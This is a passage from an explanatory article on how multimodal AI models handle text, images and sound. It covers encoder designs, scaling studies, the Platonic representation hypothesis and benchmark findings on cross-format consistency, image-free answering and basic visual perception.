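On that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was already fairly close to the average tester when it scored 38.3 per cent. Astra's result does not depend on this correction. With the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after models could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

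The score measures how efficiently a system uses actions, but not how much it costs to run or what it learned before the test. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Prior learning matters more for Chollet's definition, because a model that had practised on millions of similar games would need fewer actions. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by keeping the test games private and unlike the public ones, and it aims to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared. However, its account of Astra gives no information about the games in the model's training data.

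ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Its games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that a player can discover. Many unfamiliar tasks outside games have no winning state, and the person doing them has to decide what counts as success.

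## How does one model handle text, images, sound and video?

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, so a language model can take in a picture, a recording or a video if another component first converts it into a sequence of vectors of the right length. The main designs differ in which component does this and in how they turn the model's output back into pixels or sound.

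### From pixels and sound to tokens

To process a colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels, the software cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 patches along each side and 576 in total. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers. In the simplest design, the model multiplies each patch's 588 numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of the same length as the ones it uses for text. The picture then takes up 576 places in the model's input, about as many as 400 words of English.

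Most designs put a vision encoder between the patches and the language model. The encoder is a separate network, usually a transformer, that combines information from different patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can also reflect that the fur belongs to a dog's ear. An adapter, or projector, converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can use alongside its text tokens. These vectors don't have to correspond to any particular word.

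Processing a more detailed image takes more computation. Doubling the picture's width and height increases the number of patches from 576 to 2,304, and since attention compares each token with the others, the number of comparisons grows about sixteenfold. Developers often merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Merging them in groups of four reduces 576 tokens to 144, but small print may become unreadable.

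For sound, the software usually splits a recording into short, overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. An encoder processes these slices and might pass on one vector, or token, for every 40 milliseconds. Thirty seconds of speech would then become 750 tokens, whereas a transcript might need only 100. The extra tokens can carry tone of voice, accent and background noise, which a transcript leaves out.

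A video is mostly a series of pictures. At one frame a second and 576 tokens a frame, a minute of video takes 34,560 tokens, or 8,640 if the model merges every four patches into one token. Anything that happens between two sampled frames is lost. Researchers have traditionally used quite different encoders for images and 3D scans, because an image is a regular grid while a 3D scan is an unordered set of points (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Generalist Model*).

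### Joining an encoder to a language model

The first widely used designs combined existing networks. Many of the encoders came from OpenAI's CLIP (2021). OpenAI trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures, making each picture's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. CLIP could match pictures with existing descriptions but could not write new ones.

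DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) connected a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. DeepMind kept both unchanged and trained only the new layers that brought visual information into the language model. According to Wang, Rao and colleagues, the training data included 312 million images with text, 27 million videos with text, and 43.3 million web documents containing 185 million images. The web documents alternate pictures and text, much like few-shot prompts, and Flamingo could learn tasks from a few examples with pictures.

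LLaVA (2023) was simpler. It fed CLIP's output through a small projector straight into the language model's input. A later version used the picture size and patches in the example above, so each picture became 576 tokens. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a projector with just two layers was enough for state-of-the-art results at the time.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained only a single linear projection between a vision model and a language model, leaving both models unchanged. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. A linear projection can rotate and stretch a set of vectors, but it can add almost no knowledge of what a dog is. Much of what the vision model had learned must therefore already have been in a form the language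 model could use.

The main advantage of this design is that developers can reuse two expensive networks. Its weakness is that the encoder often processes the picture before the language model has related it to the user's question. The encoder may therefore discard a detail the user asks about, such as the number on a distant bus, and the language model cannot recover it.

### Training one model on everything

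The alternative is to train a single model on several modalities from the start, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) call such models "native". In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, they compared designs by training 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion weights. The models took in text and images and produced text.

In their early-fusion models, a linear layer converted the patches into vectors, and one transformer processed these together with the text. Their late-fusion models had a separate vision encoder, which they trained along with the rest. They fitted the results to the equation

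L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on new data, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results.

The two designs performed almost equally well. With the best choice of N and D, the loss for both fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11 per cent. Text-only models improve at a similar rate. Early fusion did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. For a given amount of computation, the best late-fusion model had more weights, so it takes more resources to run. After instruction tuning, models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6 per cent on visual questions with early fusion and 46.8 per cent with late fusion.

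A separate encoder is thus not necessary for good performance, at least at this scale. Early fusion has difficulty with large pictures because every patch goes through the whole model and the usual methods of merging patches were developed for separate encoders. Shukor and colleagues used small pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which produce 256 patches each. They caution that their laws may not hold for extremely large models.

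Meta's Chameleon (2024) converted pictures into entries from a fixed vocabulary, like words. The model could then learn to predict text and pictures with the same loss and produce both.

### Calling a separate generator

A language model that wasn't trained to generate images can also produce them by writing a description and sending it to a separate image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3 in 2023. Developers can improve or replace the generator without retraining the language model.

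The drawback is that the description has to contain everything the generator needs. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her dog and asks for a picture of the dog wearing a hat. If the language model sends only "a brown terrier in a red hat", the generator will draw a different terrier. Also sending the photograph helps, but the generator then has to interpret it by itself.

### What is known about current models

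Google has described its Gemini models as natively multimodal since 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI described GPT-4o as a single network trained across text, images and sound. A natively multimodal model, as Shukor and colleagues use the term, can still have a separate encoder, as their late-fusion models did. Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish their encoders, their training mixtures or the details of how the models generate images, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a chatbot generated a picture with its own weights or called another model.

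Models with published weights are easier to examine. One is Qwen3-VL, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) studied. The model's vision encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each image patch, and another component merges the patches before they reach the language model. Joining an encoder to a language model is therefore a design still in use.

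### Producing images and sound

To generate a picture as discrete tokens, a model needs a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that serves as a vocabulary for image regions. An image tokenizer, trained beforehand, replaces each region of a picture with the number of the closest codebook entry. The language model learns to predict these numbers one at a time, as it does with text, and a decoder turns the sequence back into pixels.

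Chameleon represented a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token takes 13 bits, so the whole picture takes 1,664 bytes. The original pixels take 786,432 bytes, over 470 times as much. Much of the pixel data is redundant, but the compression also loses fine details such as small lettering. Shukor and colleagues used continuous patches instead of an image tokenizer, but their models could not produce images.

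Diffusion works on a whole picture at once. In training, the software mixes a picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

For example, if a is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of a and a description, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

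A diffusion model can be separate from a language model and receive instructions from it as text or vectors, or both can be part of the same network. In Bagel, an open model from 2025, one network predicts text token by token and generates pictures by removing noise. The two processes share attention but have partly separate weights.

A system can produce sound in two ways. It can write text and pass it to a speech synthesiser, but then the words alone have to convey any irony or hesitation. It can also predict audio tokens from a codebook, which a decoder turns into a waveform. This takes many more tokens than text. A codec that splits each second of sound into 75 slices and uses eight codes per slice needs 600 codes a second, while a second of speech contains only two or three words.

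### Does training on one modality help another?

If different modalities teach a model about the same world, training on images should improve its handling of text, and vice versa. Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 did better on language tasks when trained with images than without. OpenAI published too little about the two versions for anyone to tell whether images were the only difference.

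The study by Shukor and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They took a language model with about a billion weights, already trained on over two trillion tokens of text, and continued its training on pictures and text. They compared it with a native model trained from scratch. On captioned pictures, the native model caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens. On text and on documents that mix text with pictures, it might need up to a trillion. Earlier training on text gave a lasting advantage mainly on text-heavy material, possibly because the first model had more training. To isolate transfer, researchers would have to give two models the same amount of text, add pictures for only one, and test both on text.

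There is better evidence that a model can learn something about vision from text alone. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models wrote programs that drew pictures. A vision system trained only on these drawings learned reasonably useful representations, so the language models must have learned a good deal about shapes and how to arrange them.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) investigated where this knowledge comes from by varying the language model's size, the amount and type of text it was trained on, the vision encoder, and the later training on pictures. It recommends a mixture of reasoning-heavy text and text that describes what things look like. This fits the idea that language contributes to vision in two ways. Proofs may teach a model to combine facts, which is useful with a diagram, and novels may teach it how things look, such as that limes are green.

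There is less evidence on whether learning to generate images helps a model understand them. The 2024 paper on MetaMorph, a model that both interprets and generates images, reported that each ability improved the other, but that training on understanding helped both abilities more than training on generation did.

More recent tests show that a model can draw very well without being equally good at understanding what to draw. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 image generators 510 prompts that introduced new rules in words and pictures. One prompt might define a plain blue square as an instruction to remove an object, and another might state that an object's weight depends on its colour. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 57.19 out of 100. On rules that contradicted ordinary knowledge, it scored 91 for the quality of its pictures but only 53 for following the rule.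 Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the scoring using hints written by people, so the exact figures call for some caution.

An and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor comprehension of the context. Bagel's attention was scattered irregularly over the prompt, and adjusting it without further training raised the overall score from 26.74 to 32.92. The gain supports their explanation, though most of the deficit remained. The experiment can't show whether learning to generate images helped these models understand the context.

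### The convergence hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that models trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which may explain why such a simple projector can connect a vision model to a language model. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows because they are different, indirect views of the same world.

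Their theoretical argument starts from an idealised model that learns which things occur together. For two things a and b, it learns vectors whose inner product, a measure of similarity, equals

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. Suppose that forks and knives each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and both together in 0.5 per cent. They occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9. If every scene has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in text, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same similarities.

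Real pictures and sentences don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no photograph straightforwardly means "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to converge only to the extent that the models' inputs share information.

To measure convergence, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were closest to it in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. The score is

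(1/n) × Σ (number of shared neighbours of item i) / k

where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours, here ten. If three of the ten nearest pictures to a lighthouse have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, that item scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Better language models generally scored higher with vision models, and more detailed captions also raised the scores. The highest score was only about 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

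### What later tests found

Larger models can also appear more similar because of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures give unrelated models higher scores when their vectors are longer. Models with more layers also have more chances of a good match when researchers report only the best pair of layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to see what scores chance would produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

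Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much even this agreement means. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other car. Among millions of items, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models from different modalities fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

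The score remained stable when they also enlarged the neighbourhoods to 1 per cent of the collection. Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Richer captions narrowed the gap only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests of video and sound, where better language models were only slightly more similar to a video model and no more similar to an audio model.

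They also found that among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with greater similarity to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions were partly responsible. With accurate, detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its similarity to a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. The stronger correlation largely persisted when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy probably matters more than length. Similarity was not significantly related to scores on maths problems.

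With good captions, the neighbour score rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. But Herbst and colleagues again looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results restore the trend for broad categories without answering the objection about fine detail. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is that models agree in a very strong sense, while shared neighbours are evidence for a weak form of agreement.

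Convergence may also depend on how models are trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their modalities show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. Next-token prediction doesn't train on such pairs. The paper reports that its text encoder, with 109 million weights, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. If so, enlarging language models is a very inefficient way to bring them closer to vision models.

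### From similarity to shared use

Two models can have similar representations but use them differently, so Murphy and Brostow tested whether a representation from one model would work inside another. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to find a rotation that lined up a language model's directions with those for image patches in Qwen3-VL. Then they applied the rotation to words they had left out.

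In one test, researchers showed Qwen3-VL a picture with a dog in each half. They took the difference between the language model's directions for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to the patches in the left half. Qwen3-VL then identified an elephant on the left and still a dog on the right. Across such tests with four language models, three of them trained only on text, the swap worked in 92 per cent of cases.

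Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Vectors from language models still pushed the classifiers towards the right category, but with only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. In the other direction, the figure was 20 per cent. About two-thirds of the effect also raised the scores of closely related categories, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the models share mainly broad structure. The method failed for vision models trained without category labels. The labels come from people, so some of the structure the classifiers share with language may come from the labels rather than the pictures.

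*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to inferring a shared model of reality from similar vectors. A vector can correlate with dogs without representing dogs, because it may correlate equally well with fur or with photographs taken in parks. The paper suggests that researchers look at how a model uses a representation in particular tasks. Murphy and Brostow's experiments partly do this, though identifying objects is a simple use of a representation.

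Models may be less alike in how they reason. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they were similar mainly in the layers that process the input. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more similar to one another than trained ones (scores of 0.864 and 0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the models' common architecture.

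### One mechanism or several skills?

Whether a multimodal model has one general mechanism or several skills joined together depends on which parts its modalities share. Some of Shukor and colleagues' models were mixtures of experts, in which a learned router sends each token to one of eight subnetworks, called experts, in a layer. Although nobody assigned the experts to text or images, those in the first and last layers tended to specialise in one or the other, while those in the middle layers handled more of both. This suggests specialised input and output stages with a more general stage between them. These models also did better than ones with experts assigned to text or images in advance.

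Two modalities can use the same expert without using the same procedure, because one expert can contain several procedures. A stronger test would be to teach a model something in one modality and check whether it can use it in another. For example, researchers could train a model on sums in base 9 using only typed digits, then test it on photographs of such sums. If its accuracy rose as much for photographs as for text, the model would be using the same procedure to add in both.

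A text-only model connected to a program that reads digits from photographs would also pass this test. It would have one general procedure for addition and a separate skill for reading. A harder test would use problems that are difficult to describe in words, such as whether two irregular pieces of broken pottery fit together. A model that turns everything into words should do poorly on these, even if its verbal reasoning is excellent. Another test is whether the model gives consistent answers across modalities, but agreement alone cannot show how it reached them.

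Intervening inside the model can provide more direct evidence. The task vectors described earlier make a language model perform a task without instructions or examples. In 2024, Luo, Darrell and Bar reported that a task vector taken from text examples could also make a vision-language model perform the same task on a picture. Their tasks were simple and had short answers. The evidence for a general mechanism would be much stronger if this also worked for a procedure with several steps, learned from text and applied to pictures that are hard to describe in words.

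## Do skills shown in text carry over to images and sound?

The most direct test is to give a model the same problem in two formats. A model that can solve a pair of typed equations should also be able to solve them in a screenshot, because the algebra is the same. If it does worse on the screenshot, it may have misread the symbols, or read them correctly and then reasoned less well. A good experiment has to separate these possibilities.

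### Typed questions and pictures of them

*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a test that compares a model's answers to the same question in different formats. The model first transcribes a picture of the question, then answers it in three formats: typed, as a picture, and as a mixture, such as a picture of the background information with a typed question. The main scores count only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. To keep the pictures easy to read, the researchers used high-resolution black type on white and left out questions of more than 800 characters.

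Most of the questions came from MMLU and two other existing sets, one of school science questions and one of maths word problems. The researchers also generated systems of linear equations that no model could have seen. Each system uses only digits and the letters A to E and has a single whole-number solution.

The consistency score is the percentage of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all three formats, whether correct or not. Across 15 models it ranged from 6.6 for the small DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3 and GPT-4o-mini at 71.3. Misreading explains very little of the inconsistency, since including the questions that GPT-4o-mini transcribed wrongly changed its score only from 71.3 to 71.2.

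Inconsistency across formats can hide much of a model's ability. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 85.9 per cent of the maths word problems in at least one format but only 36.7 per cent in all three, so its success depended on the format for about half the problems. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one format on 8.7 per cent of the questions it could answer in another. Some of this variation is probably unrelated to pictures, because a model can also give different answers to two typed wordings of the same question.

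On the existing question sets, most models did best with typed text. Those questions might have appeared as text in the training data, which is why the new equations matter. On these, nine models scored higher with typed text and six with pictures, and in seven of the 15 cases the difference was less than two points. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text, but these results only weakly support that. The evidence that format matters is stronger. Gemma-3 with 4 billion weights solved 75.2 per cent of the typed equations and 57.4 per cent of the pictured ones, while the smallest InternVL3 model solved 14.0 per cent of the typed equations and 33.3 per cent of the pictured ones.

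If a model reasons better from text than from images, telling it to transcribe the picture before solving the problem should help. GPT-5-mini improved on several question sets with this instruction, but a small DeepSeek model lost about 13 points on MMLU. The picture's colour and resolution also affected answers, even when the model had read the text correctly. The font made no clear difference.

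### Two notations for the same problem

A picture of typed text is a narrow test of vision, because a model can pass by reading well. In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) instead used subjects that have both a written and a visual notation. A chess position can be written as a line of letters and numbers or shown as a picture of the board. Similarly, a molecule can be represented as a string of symbols or a structural diagram, a tune as letters or sheet music, and a network as a table of zeros and ones or a drawing of dots joined by lines.

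The researchers wrote 3,200 multiple-choice questions in 16 tasks and gave them to 21 models. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table shows results for two of the strongest models.

| Subject | GPT-5: text | GPT-5: image | GPT-5: both | Claude Opus 4.1: text | Claude Opus 4.1: image | Claude Opus 4.1: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
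| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| Networks | 79.1 | 68.4 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 93.6 |

GPT-5 could answer most questions about a tune written in letters but did little better than guessing from sheet music. Having both notations seldom helped much, and adding the drawing of a network slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score. GPT-5 was an exception on networks, answering almost every question with both notations but fewer than 80 per cent with either alone.

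Overall, GPT-5 answered 80.4 per cent of questions correctly from text and 63.2 per cent from images, and it chose the same option in both formats 62.7 per cent of the time. Independent answers would agree by chance 53.2 per cent of the time, with both right in 50.8 per cent of cases (0.804 × 0.632) and both the same wrong option in 2.4 per cent (0.196 × 0.368 / 3). The highest agreement possible with these scores is 82.8 per cent, so GPT-5 was only about a third of the way from chance to the maximum. Even that may overstate its consistency, because some questions are easy in either format.

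This pattern could mean that a model has separate skills for text and images, or that it has one good way of reasoning for both but perceives images poorly. Tang and colleagues found that models often made mistakes about networks when the boundary between two image patches fell near a crossing of lines, which is a failure of perception. Text also posed difficulties, because tokens often split chemical formulas at meaningless points. Unlike REST, *SEAM* did not exclude questions that a model had misperceived, so its large gaps can't all count as failures to carry reasoning from one format to another.

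### Reading a text without using it the same way

The best evidence that a model can read text in a picture and still answer wrongly comes from experiments that check whether it could read the particular words it needed. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly from a typed article but wrongly from a picture of it. When the model transcribed the pictures, it recovered 98.7 per cent of the words. The researchers then checked the transcriptions for the sentences that the model had quoted as evidence when working from typed text. It had transcribed 93.3 per cent of these sentences almost completely for the questions it got wrong from the picture, and 94.8 per cent for those it got right in both formats. The difference was not statistically significant, so illegible evidence cannot explain most of the errors. The model may still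 read less carefully when answering a question than when transcribing.

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested how models respond when a passage contradicts something they have learned. They asked each of 13 models a question five times without a passage, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times it was asked.

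On one of the two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the typed passage about 21 per cent of the time and the pictured one about 53 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were about 30 and 41 per cent. The two rates differed by less than ten percentage points for nine of the ten open models, and the two LLaVA models followed typed passages more often than pictured ones. This is surprising because earlier studies had mostly found that models favour text over images.

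The researchers also gave models two passages with different false answers, one typed and one pictured. On the same dataset, seven of the ten open models tended to follow whichever came second. Telling models to consider both formats didn't reliably help. When the picture came first, this instruction moved GPT-5.4's score from 1.8 to 71.3 on a scale from −100 (follows only the typed passage) to 100 (follows only the pictured one).

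To rule out misreading, Lee and colleagues had three of the open models transcribe the pictures. The transcripts scored between 98.4 and nearly 100 out of 100 for overlap with the original text. The researchers conclude that the fault lies mainly in how models integrate the two formats rather than in perception.

Other results from Lee and colleagues make this less certain. They did not run the transcription check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the strongest preference for pictures. They also changed how the software resized and divided pictures for Qwen2.5-VL, copying LLaVA's method without changing the model's weights. Qwen2.5-VL's preference then moved from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Preparing LLaVA's pictures in Qwen's way had little effect. The way a picture is prepared can therefore change how a model uses the words in it. Lee and colleagues call the origin of the instability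 an open question and suggest starting with how models process visual input.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) proposes a mechanism for a related problem, in which the picture shows a person or thing instead of text. When a question mentions a familiar name, a model's early layers bring in stored facts about it. A passage that contradicts those facts can suppress them, but only if the model recognises early enough that the question and passage share a subject. In the experiments, models relied on memory more often when a picture replaced the name in the passage. They relied on it less when the question and passage contained the same picture, but this effect weakened with two different pictures of the same subject. The models evidently matched identical pictures more easily than they recognised the same subject in different ones.

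A model that transcribes clean type almost perfectly can also misread a word when its surroundings suggest a different one. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested four models on 781 pictures in which a printed word did not suit its surroundings. GPT-5.2 reported the actual word 67.4 per cent of the time and substituted one suggested by the context 29.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers covered the surroundings in grey, it reported the actual word 84.3 per cent of the time, although the word's pixels had not changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 85.0 to 96.8 per cent.

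*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested people and six models on pictures containing two texts, one formed by outlines and the other by shading. People could read nearly all of both, while the models read almost only the outlined text. When the outlined text was illegible, the models transcribed the shaded text correctly in at least 93.7 per cent of cases, so they could see shading. Telling them to look for two texts mostly led them to produce a second text that was not in the picture.

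### Answering without the image

A model can also do well on an image benchmark without using the images. If a question asks what colour the pavement is, "grey" is a good guess. Some questions describe a patient's symptoms in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis, and others have obviously implausible wrong options. A model may also have seen the question and its answer in training.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models confidently describe an image that nobody supplied, which they call a mirage. They wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image. On average, the frontier models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image as if it were there more than 60 per cent of the time. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images,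 Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it called the result normal.

They then removed the images from six well-known benchmarks. Four frontier models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original scores. The figure ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because they include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. A model that scored 70 per cent with the images could expect to score 50 per cent by guessing without them, which is 71 per cent of its original score. Subtracting the score expected from guessing gives a fairer measure. The next table does this for three of the other benchmarks, using Asadi and colleagues' counts of the questions models answered correctly without images.

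| Benchmark (number of options) | Model | Score with images | Score without | Share kept | Share kept, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (4) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro (4) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (5) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 57% |
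| MicroVQA (5) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 on MicroVQA without the images and 36.7 points higher with them. This conflicts with Asadi and colleagues' statement that images always added less than models scored without them. Still, a quarter to a half of the above-chance score remained without the images. MMMU-Pro is particularly telling because its designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

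That kind of filtering may miss many questions that a model can answer without the image. Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower than when they left out the image without comment. They suggest that a model uses subtler patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if it had an image.

To see how well a model could do using such patterns alone, they trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model and scored over ten per cent higher than radiologists on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is a poor test of reading X-rays, but weaker evidence about the frontier models, which had not had the same training on its questions and may well have been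 using the images.

The researchers also removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions. The three models scored between 67.1 and 72.8 per cent on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions when given the images, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they must have been using the images. On MicroVQA, which consists of questions about microscope images, their scores fell to between 15.4 and 23.2 per cent, about what guessing would produce. But the procedure exaggerates the fall because it removes the easiest questions and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which is probably why GPT-5.1 scored below chance.

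A test without images cannot show what a model does when given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone cannot show whether a model ignored an image. Researchers can only infer how much the image mattered by comparing the model's answers with and without it.

In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for individual questions. They estimate a model's chance of answering correctly with the image alone, the text alone, both and neither. Suppose the chances are 30 per cent with the image, 35 with the text and 90 with both. Having both adds 55 points to the better single result, so the question needs both. If the text alone gave 85 per cent, adding the image would gain only five points, and the question would be a poor test of vision.

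Such estimates depend on which models the researchers test, since a question about a graph can look faulty when the models are just bad at graphs. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine models' answers with a separate estimate of where the relevant information is. They checked the method against 3,000 questions that people had labelled by trying to answer them from the image, the text or both. It identified the type of question better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

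### Things that children can see

Testing very simple perception also reduces the influence of knowledge and wording. Two benchmarks from 2024 made this approach well known. BLINK consists of classic computer vision problems that need no special knowledge. People scored 95.7 per cent on it, far ahead of the leading models of the time. *Vision language models are blind* used even simpler tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross.

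*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 388 questions that draws ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. Its 22 question types include finding the odd one out, following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and imagining a shape from another side. About two-thirds of the questions are not multiple choice, which makes guessing difficult, and the wording reveals little about the answers.

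Adults averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, and the next best scored about 15 points lower. In a small comparison with children, Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. The table gives scores for three types of question.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different item | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
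| Find the same item | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |

These models came out in late 2025, so their scores may not hold for current ones. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Few six-year-olds could answer any of those questions, yet the children were better than the model at visually following a line. This contrast is hard to explain if one general ability underlies all of a model's results.

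Part of the difficulty may be putting the answer into words. A person can trace a tangled line without describing each bend, but a model that answers in text has to express the route in some form as it reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore also let image generators draw on the picture, with promising results on line-following and finding differences, though the generators were still unreliable. Low scores on text answers to these tasks may therefore underestimate what a model can see.

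### Listening to how someone speaks

The same questions apply to sound, which researchers have studied less. A model that relies only on the words in a recording will miss the speaker's accent, pitch and mood. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving a model a recording and a written instruction to describe one aspect of how the person speaks, such as the emotion or the typical features of the voice.

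Language models gave each description two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well it did what the instruction asked and one for how well it agreed with existing records of the speaker's gender, accent, pitch, speed and other traits.

| Model | Follows the instruction | Agrees with the records |
|---|---|---|
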